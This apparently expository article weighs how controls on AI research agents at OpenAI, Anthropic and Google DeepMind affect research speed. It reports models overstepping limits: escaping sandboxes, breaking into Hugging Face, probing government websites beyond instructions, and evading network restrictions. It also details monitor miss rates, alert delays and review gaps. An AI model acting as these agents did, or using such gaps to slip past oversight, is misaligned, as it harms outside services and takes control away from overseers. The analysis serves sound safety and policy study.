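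As a harder test, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this figure does not apply to ordinary use, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Even a modest miss rate matters at the scale of Anthropic's internal platform. If all 21,000 blocks in August were correct and the monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions, about 4,400 dangerous actions would have gone ahead. The true number could be very different, because some of the blocks were presumably mistakes and the internal monitor blocks so much less often than auto mode did in the test that it may work differently. Most of the misses would probably be accidents that staff could repair. Still,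 the calculation shows why Anthropic also reviews transcripts afterward.

### Review after the action at OpenAI

OpenAI relies more on review after the action. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system in March, when a model read the agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. By June, the system covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The article summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who point out that a warning can arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code.

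In August OpenAI tied its monitoring rules to the class of model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) requires monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For the more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that by October the rules also covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

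OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of checks in which each stage uses more compute on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the stages in order. First, detectors that use little compute look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcripts with network logs before the system alerts a person. For coding agents and the most advanced training runs, the checks start with the reviewer model.

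Agents and training runs normally continue during these checks. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. By October urgent alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes, and some paused the work automatically. The reviewer model checks coding agents at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

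The rule on pausing settles in advance what happens when staff are unsure, but it also makes false alarms expensive. A false alarm that stops a run on 1,000 GPUs for an hour wastes 1,000 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 at the prices SkyPilot paid. This hardly matters if such alarms are rare, but staff would have a strong incentive to dismiss them quickly if they came every day.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, although this varies a good deal between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total overhead is unknown. In the models of research output, monitoring slows research by about 4% or less at a company that uses 30% of its research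 compute to run agents.

Human review would cost far more than automatic monitoring. Monitoring at OpenAI's rate would have added less than $2 to the token bill of SkyPilot's agent. A person would have needed about thirty hours to review the agent's requests.

OpenAI has tested the new monitors on its worst known failure, replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring because of this incident, so the test should at least have produced an alert. Diario TI reports that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the real incident began.

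A case from September is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model got out of its isolated environment and onto the internet. Business Today reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a staff member was investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it improved the isolation. But one detected case does not show how many others the system missed.

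An alert also protects a company only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Monitoring may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that newer models are harder to monitor, and Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the trend to continue.

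### The methods compared

The table compares the main methods by their overhead and by what they fail to stop. Its figures come from different companies and kinds of work, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | Delay | Staff | Extra compute | What it tends to miss | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval of every step | Minutes, or overnight if reviewers work one shift | About 52,000 people for a billion decisions a month at 30 seconds each | Almost none | Whatever tired reviewers approve; Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands | Prevents it if the reviewer notices |
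| Online monitor | Usually seconds | A few people for difficult cases | A small amount for auto mode | 7% to 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's tests of auto mode | Prevents it if the monitor recognises it |
| Risk-tiered autonomy | None for most jobs, full approval delay for the rest | Depends on the share of jobs in the top tier | Little | Dangerous jobs in a low tier | Prevents it only in tiers with a check beforehand |
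| Budget | None until the money runs out | One decision per project or instalment | None | Harm that needs little compute | Does not prevent it |
| Automatic review within the hour | None unless an alert pauses the work | About 50 cases a week at Anthropic | About 20% of monitored inference at OpenAI | Harm that the reviewing model does not recognise | Too late for fast harm |
| Weekly audit of a sample | None | A few hours a week | None | Most rare events | Too late |

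Making an agent wait for a person to approve every step slows research considerably and protects poorly. Human approval might protect well if reviewers saw only a few requests and had time to study them. No experiment has measured how many dangerous requests people catch under those conditions, but the testers caught fewer as a session went on, which suggests that reviewers with fewer requests would catch more.

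The other methods fail in different ways, so a company gains by combining them. A budget limits an unauthorised training run even if the online monitor misses it, and the monitor can stop an agent from sending data outside the company, which takes too little compute for a budget to prevent. But two automatic checks that use similar models may miss the same thing, so they add less protection than two independent checks.

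### Setting the tiers

Risk-tiered autonomy reserves people's attention for the jobs that most need it, so most of its benefit depends on how a company defines the tiers. OpenAI defines its tiers by a model's capabilities and stage of development. For more capable models, it restricts access to networks and tools, isolates testing and adds protection for the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes, or isolated environments, as the main safeguard during research, with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model internally.

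A risk tier defined by a minimum level of capability covers more models over time. When OpenAI required monitoring for models at the level of Sol or above, the rule covered its most advanced models. It will also cover every stronger model released later, and eventually almost all work. That may be right if the danger depends on what a model can do. If it depends on how a model's capabilities compare with the company's defences, the threshold should rise as the defences improve.

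For individual jobs, a company can consider scale, reversibility and access to model weights. The example below is invented.

| Job | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A five-minute run on a toy model in the agent's own workspace | Starts at once; automatic review follows |
| A run within the project's budget that uses shared data | An online monitor checks it first |
| A run that takes the project past 1,000 GPU-hours in a week | An engineer approves the plan and its estimated cost |
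| A job that loads the newest model's weights, deletes shared data or connects to the internet | A person approves it, and it runs on isolated machines |

Scale is the easiest to measure if the company counts GPU-hours by project. Reversibility takes more judgement. Deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists, and a faulty training run wastes only compute if nobody uses the result, but publishing data cannot be undone. Access to weights needs little judgement, because the system that stores them can block any job that lacks permission. A job that meets several of these conditions should receive the strictest treatment that applies.

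A job's risk tier should depend on facts the scheduler can check, such as the job's permissions, and not on the agent's description of the job. Help Net Security reports that people who review an agent's code tend to accept the agent's account of what it did. Anthropic withholds such explanations from its classifier for the same reason.

The saving can be large. Suppose that only two of the 100 jobs submitted each hour by the company's 200 agents need a person's approval. The company would then need one reviewer on duty instead of at least nine, and that reviewer could spend ten minutes on each job. Under the standard queueing assumptions, each of the two would wait five minutes on average for its review to begin. The other 98 would start without waiting.

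The remaining delay would vary by team. A team that studies how to train small models might never need approval, while a team that tests the newest model for dangerous behaviour might need it for nearly every job. Safety research often requires access to the newest model, so a rule meant to improve safety could slow some safety research. The company could reduce the delay by giving such teams permanent isolated machines and approving a whole series of tests at once.

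### Budgets, audits and the speed of harm

A budget limits how much compute an agent can waste or misuse before the next review. Suppose an agent has a quota of 64 GPUs and an engineer audits its work once a week. It could use 10,752 GPU-hours on an unauthorised run between audits. With a budget of 500 GPU-hours, a run on all 64 GPUs would have to stop in less than eight hours.

Smaller budgets limit the damage more but need renewing more often. If this agent stopped every 500 GPU-hours and waited half an hour for a renewal, it would lose about 6% of its time. It could avoid the delay by requesting the renewal after 400 GPU-hours, since the remaining 100 would keep it running for another hour and a half. That would work during the day, but at night the company would need either someone on duty or a budget large enough to last until morning.

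An audit of randomly chosen jobs finds common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose agents run 20,000 jobs in a week and an engineer reads the logs of fifty. If 1% of the jobs break a rule, the engineer has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. If only one job breaks a rule, the chance is one in 400. This is why Anthropic's staff read the cases that automatic review ranks highest instead of a random sample.

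Random samples can also measure how much the automatic checks miss. OpenAI's reviewer model examines a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors clear. If it found ten real problems in that sample, the company could estimate that about 190 more had gone unnoticed in the other 95%. The estimate would not include problems that the reviewer failed to recognise.

Whether an audit comes in time depends on how fast the harm happens. The agents in the July incident took more than 30 hours to get from their first escape to Hugging Face's systems, so a review every half hour would have had about sixty chances to catch them. A weekly audit would probably have had none. An unauthorised training run may also take hours or days, and staff can stop it before it finishes. Flawed code in a shared program takes little work to remove on the first day, but a great deal once months of experiments have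 relied on it.

An agent could copy a model's weights or publish confidential data within minutes, and the company could not take them back. For harm of this kind, a review half an hour later is not much better than one days later. The company can learn from the review what it has lost and which other agents to stop, but only a check before the job starts, or a rule that keeps the weights out of the agent's reach, can prevent the loss.

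## What happened when OpenAI tightened its research environment in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tightened the controls on its research clusters within days, and it later published figures on how its researchers' GPU use changed. These figures are the most detailed public record of how such controls affected research at a working AI company. Because OpenAI imposed the controls in an emergency, the figures don't separate the disruption caused by the change from the effect of the controls themselves.

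### The July shutdown

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Astra, the unreleased model that later came under the tightest restrictions, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

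On July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. In reinforcement learning, if the task is to write a program, the system has to run the program to decide whether to reward the model. It runs the program in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine, so training runs that rely on containers cannot score the model's attempts without them. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does not require running the model's code.

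OpenAI also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. This was blocking approval applied to whole lines of work instead of single jobs. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, though OpenAI did not give a percentage.

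For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on August 18, four weeks after the shutdown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources toward safety in the meantime.

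OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions on August 7 because it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It placed Astra and other research on cyber capabilities under its strictest safeguards and required Astra to run in research environments with higher security. Many of these workloads could not meet the new standard immediately, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which presumably delayed research into new capabilities more.

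### Where the GPUs went

In the week after August 7, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class work fell a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes of model rose 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These three figures are enough to work out the relative size of the two kinds of work. If A is the allocation to Astra before August 7 and B is the allocation to other models, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

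and B is about 2.9 times A. The part of the fall that other work did not offset is 15% of 0.592A, or 0.089A. Dividing that by the original total of 3.9A gives a drop of about 2.3%.

| GPU allocation (original total = 100) | Before August 7 | The week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

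OpenAI gave the offset only as "about 85 percent". If the true figure was between 80% and 90%, the total fell by 1.4% to 3.2%.

The comparison covers one week and only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Its starting point was also unusual, because OpenAI had already restricted this work in July and most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safeguards. Some of the later fall may therefore have come from tests finishing rather than from the new rules preventing research. The 59.2% fall also excludes any Astra research that had stopped in July, because OpenAI measured it from a period when controls were already tight.

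July and August probably differed because the two controls covered different amounts of work. In July OpenAI closed a service that many training runs needed whatever model they used, so researchers could not keep those runs going by switching models. In August the tightest rules applied mainly to one class of model, and researchers could use the free machines for other models. A company that restricts only its most dangerous jobs can therefore expect to keep most of its GPUs busy. OpenAI may also have moved some GPUs to other work in July, such as pretraining, which its figures on reinforcement learning would not include.

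The Next Web observed that OpenAI had moved the compute to other models rather than leaving it idle, even though the company wanted its restriction to work. If the restriction was meant to keep Astra out of poorly isolated environments, moving the GPUs did no harm. In a rule meant to slow AI development as a whole, the same shift would be a serious weakness, because researchers could use most of the compute to make progress elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should consider where restricted compute goes.

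### Why steady GPU use can hide a slowdown

The exponents in the models of research output imply that a 2.3% drop in compute would slow research by only 1% to 2% if all GPU-hours were equally useful. OpenAI described a much larger loss. It wrote in August that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That description covers the July shutdown as well as the August rules, and OpenAI, under criticism for an accident, had a reason to emphasise what it was giving up for safety. Even so, GPU allocation probably understates the loss.

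Researchers who can use any model normally give their machines to the work they think most valuable, so when OpenAI restricted Astra, they had to fill the free machines with work they had ranked lower. This extra work filled 85% of the lost machine time. If an hour on another model contributed half as much to research as the Astra hour it replaced, the extra work made up for about 43% of the lost research. If it contributed a tenth as much, the extra work made up for less than 9%. The actual ratio is unknown and probably varied between teams, since switching models was fairly easy for a team comparing general training methods but not for one investigating a fault in Astra.

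The loss also depends on how well results from other models carry over to Astra, as it does for the cap on job size in the models of research output. If they carried over badly, researchers had to repeat the work later or go ahead without knowing whether their ideas would work at the frontier. In the extreme case, delaying the largest planned run could hold up every later project that needed its results, even if other jobs filled all of its GPUs.

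GPU figures also leave out staff time. While an engineer spends August moving a training system to a new environment, they aren't improving the training method, but GPU use may not fall, because colleagues' jobs can keep the cluster full. OpenAI did not publish how many hours teams spent on this work.

August's record number of experiments per active experimenter doesn't rule out a considerable slowdown, because OpenAI's compute had also grown. Researchers may also have run many small experiments on machines they would otherwise have used for a few large ones. The average may also leave out people who run no experiments, which could raise it further. Suppose 80 researchers run twelve small experiments each and 20 others run two large ones each, for an average of ten. If a restriction stops all the large experiments, the average among those still active rises to twelve, although the total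 falls from 1,000 to 960.

Researchers also used agents much more during the same weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlighted OpenAI's chart of what the median researcher's agents cost per day. The cost stayed at around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. The controls clearly did not stop researchers from using agents to write code and answer questions. They may even have caused some of the increase, since agents could help teams rebuild their workflows. But agent use is an input to research, and it rose fourfold while OpenAI's largest planned training run was waiting to start.

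### The second halt

On September 20, a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitors detected the escape, and the company stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

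*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), published by the Associated Press on September 26, describes the halt as OpenAI's second in three months. Hours before announcing it, the company had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a model's escape from containment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), although the timing of the announcement suggested a connection to the agents' activity on government websites. TechSpot also reports that the kill switch meant to shut the model down failed.

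The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, some of which let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before restarting. The pause may have saved some research time later if one of the problems would otherwise have caused another incident.

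The two pauses stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models for a total of about 25 days, or 7% of a year. This understates the delay to the largest planned run, which waited longer than the first pause lasted. It probably overstates the delay to the company's research as a whole, because other research continued.

### Releases and staffing from September to December

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web, less than four weeks after restricting research on it. The quick release is only weak evidence that the controls did little to slow research, because much of the work on a model happens months before its release. Restrictions imposed in July and August would mainly delay later models.

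OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The decision delayed a product more than it delayed research, since OpenAI's researchers could still learn from the existing model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model.

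Pretraining seems to have gone well throughout. OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and an unreleased internal model scored better still. He points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, so it leaves out at least half of what matters. The summer restrictions mainly affected reinforcement learning, so OpenAI could have lost a good deal of progress there without any effect on these scores.

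The time that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment also rose, by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Growth picked up after July, but OpenAI did not say how much of the increase came before then. Some of it came from new staff, who took no time from other projects, and the rest came from existing researchers who changed fields. If safety had taken up a tenth of all research time in January, and the whole increase had come from existing staff, other research would have lost just under 9% of its labour. New hiring made the actual loss smaller. Counting it as a loss assumes that safety work contributes nothing to research progress, which is doubtful when a company cannot run its newest model until it has made the environment safe.

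In November OpenAI said that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It did not estimate the delay in weeks, and slower releases do not necessarily mean equally slower research.

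Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how fast its research would have gone without the controls. Its compute was growing and its models were improving while it changed the rules, and there was no similar company without an incident to compare it with. OpenAI also chose which figures to publish, and it had reason to appear both careful and still competitive. Figures showing real restrictions and busy GPUs support both impressions.

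OpenAI may be able to measure the effect on research speed more accurately from its own records. Because it moved workloads to the new environments one at a time, it could compare teams that moved early with teams that were still waiting, and measure how long each team took to return to its previous rate of work after moving. Safety teams went first and difficult workloads probably went last, so this would not be a true experiment, but it would still be more informative than total GPU use, especially if OpenAI compared teams doing similar research.

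### The cost of the change and the cost of the controls

Much of the delay in July and August came from adding controls to a research system already in use. Researchers had designed their workflows around the old container service, and when it closed, many teams had to change their systems at the same time. A company that builds strong isolation from the start also has to pay for the engineering, but it does not have to stop training runs to do the work. OpenAI's summer is therefore a poor guide to how much the same controls slow research once they are in place, though it is more useful for judging what a company risks by postponing them until after an incident.

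OpenAI has said less about the compute and staff time needed to keep the controls running. Monitoring adds a 20% compute overhead, and safety reviews take staff time at every stage. OpenAI also keeps teams of its strongest models trying to break out of the research environments, which uses compute that researchers could otherwise have.

Isolation can also make some training tasks worse. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so a model learning to search the web has to practise on stored pages. The run that went wrong in September already used stored pages. The model had to identify a person from biographical clues, and it tried to reach other search engines after its search tool returned irrelevant results. Better collections of stored pages would reduce this problem, but someone has to build and update them. The loss should be small for tasks that need no outside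 information, such as mathematics or most programming exercises.

The September halt suggests that controls already in place can make later interruptions shorter. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days, whereas many workloads were still on hold four weeks after the July shutdown. But the two incidents involved different faults, and July's required much more rebuilding, so the September halt might have been shorter even without the work done over the summer.

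OpenAI expects that it will have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, so pauses may repeatedly slow its research. An 11-day halt every three months would take up 44 days a year, or 12% of the training time of its most capable models. That would probably slow research on those models more than monitoring does. A company that wants safety measures to slow its research less might therefore gain more by preventing incidents, or by limiting how much work it has to stop after one, than by reducing the overhead of monitoring.

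Anthropic responded more narrowly to its own incidents. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company paused its outside cybersecurity testing and later restarted it. Pausing one kind of evaluation should slow research much less than closing a service that training depends on. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, but it described that decision as independent of any security incident, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), so the delay doesn't show how much its response to the incidents slowed research.

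By November OpenAI had better ways to stop individual jobs. The Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that the system stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping one run on 1,000 GPUs for a day loses 24,000 GPU-hours, while stopping 20,000 GPUs for two weeks loses 6.7 million. A company can limit itself to stopping the affected run only if it is confident that its other runs do not share the fault. In September OpenAI stopped the affected run first, then halted the rest because it had not yet confirmed that the gap was closed.

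## Surveys and outside assessments of how much speed is at stake

If controls made a company's AI research agents useless, it would still have its human researchers, so it would lose only the speed that the agents add. That loss is roughly the most that controls on agents can slow research. Estimates of it range from close to zero at Google DeepMind to nearly two fifths of the present pace at Anthropic.

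### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen key employees. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this figure very uncertain.

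If the old rate is 1, the present rate is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, or 0.72. Without AI's help, Anthropic would therefore progress at 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old rate, losing 0.72/1.9, or 38%, of its present pace.

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 instead of 1.9. The table shows how much of its current pace Anthropic would lose under different assumptions.

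| Present pace (old rate = 1) | Half of the acceleration due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 27% | 33% |
| 1.9 | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 2.8 | 32% | 51% | 64% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 53% | 67% |

These are shares of progress in capabilities, some of which comes from larger training runs rather than better research. If growth in training compute supplied half of the old rate and still supplies the same amount, research contributes 1.4 of the present 1.9, and losing AI's 0.72 would slow research itself by about 51%.

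The calculation also assumes that AI added nothing to the old rate. Anthropic's staff already used AI tools before October 2025, and if those tools helped, losing all AI would reduce research speed by more than 38%. The loss from controls can also exceed the bound if they stop people's work too. When OpenAI closed its container service in July, its human researchers could not run the affected training either.

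Most compute controls should slow research by far less than the bound. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that drafts code and explains results is still useful if it needs permission to launch a job. If a control made agents 10% less useful and their contribution shrank in proportion, Anthropic's research would slow by about 4%.

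### How far to trust the estimate

The index covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. METR also says that the old rate may have been unusually low, which would make the current rate look more impressive. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if automation is still speeding up research.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos model and that its pace did not change lastingly. Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

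Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and refused a small number of requests for data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies provide it with access and tokens. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic, judging that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

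### Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. If that is right, controls on agents barely slow its research. The evidence included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April.

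Google DeepMind's capability index, built from 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is consistent with either no acceleration or a 30% acceleration. If the whole difference were real and due to AI, losing the agents would slow the company's progress by 23%. The company attributes Argon's above-trend score to greater investment and more compute.

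Google's leaders have given a more dramatic account. In the week of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. At the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, had driven the recent leap in its models' capabilities, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Neither said how large the effect was. Their remarks do not refute the report, because compute and investment could still account for most of the improvement even if AI helped with every new model. But they do cast doubt on an estimate of zero for the months after the report.

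The gap between the two companies may be real. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, estimates a larger engineering speedup from AI at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and a much smaller one at Google DeepMind than at either. A control that seriously slows research at Anthropic could therefore make little difference at Google DeepMind.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In the survey where the median answer was 40% of team headcount, OpenAI also asked its staff how much compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

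The Cobb-Douglas formula can convert these answers into research speed. A team that loses 30% of its compute works at 0.7^γ times its former speed, where γ is again the weight of compute, and one that loses 40% of its staff works at 0.6^(1 − γ) times its former speed. Researchers who would accept either loss to keep the agents presumably consider the two about equally bad. Setting the two speeds equal gives a γ of 0.59, which happens to match the lowest estimate that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's spending. Either loss would then slow the team by about 19%, so the agents are worth about that share of its present speed.

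Losing 30% of compute would slow the team by 14% to 24%, using the exponents of 0.43 to 0.78 in the models of research output. This is well below the 38% for Anthropic, though the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's staff were judging their own teams over three months, which is too short for a team to reorganise around the loss. They may also have disagreed on whether "team compute" includes the compute that runs the agents.

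Asking about the trade is still more informative than asking people how much faster they feel, because they have to compare agents with something else they need. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That result gives only a minimum value for the new model, since the researchers would have the same preference whether it was worth two engineers or ten.

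The answers also suggest that a shortage of compute is not the only thing holding research back, or that agents stretch the supply. Otherwise, giving up 30% of compute to keep the agents would make no sense. METR likewise saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. If it does, quotas would slow research more than they do now, though approval delays might not.

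### Why self-reports overstate the gain

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the figure applied to the whole company, losing the agents would slow its work by more than 90%.

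METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Faster researchers still share the same GPUs and wait for the same training runs. With the weights for labour and compute implied by OpenAI's survey, twelve times as much labour on unchanged compute would make research only about 2.8 times as fast. People may also include in their estimates work that would not have been worth doing by hand, such as a tenth version of a chart.

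Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without them. The speed-up would have to extend to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

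Counts of code have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain implied by that figure if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

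The clearest evidence that people misjudge their own speed is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its main results. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks and could use AI tools on only some of them. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' error is still a reason to distrust self-reports. The result also suggests that Anthropic's old rate of progress included little help from AI, which supports using that rate as the baseline.

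METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and a larger group. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR (2026) concluded in February that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up for an experiment. Companies could have the same difficulty measuring the effect of controls by taking agents away from volunteers.

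Better surveys would remove only some of these problems. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

### Why the bound may rise

The bound grows as agents contribute more. Suppose Anthropic's pace reached three times the old rate, but its people could still manage only 1.18 times the old rate without AI. Losing the agents would then reduce the pace by 61% instead of 38%. A control that made agents 10% less useful would reduce it by about 6% instead of 4%.

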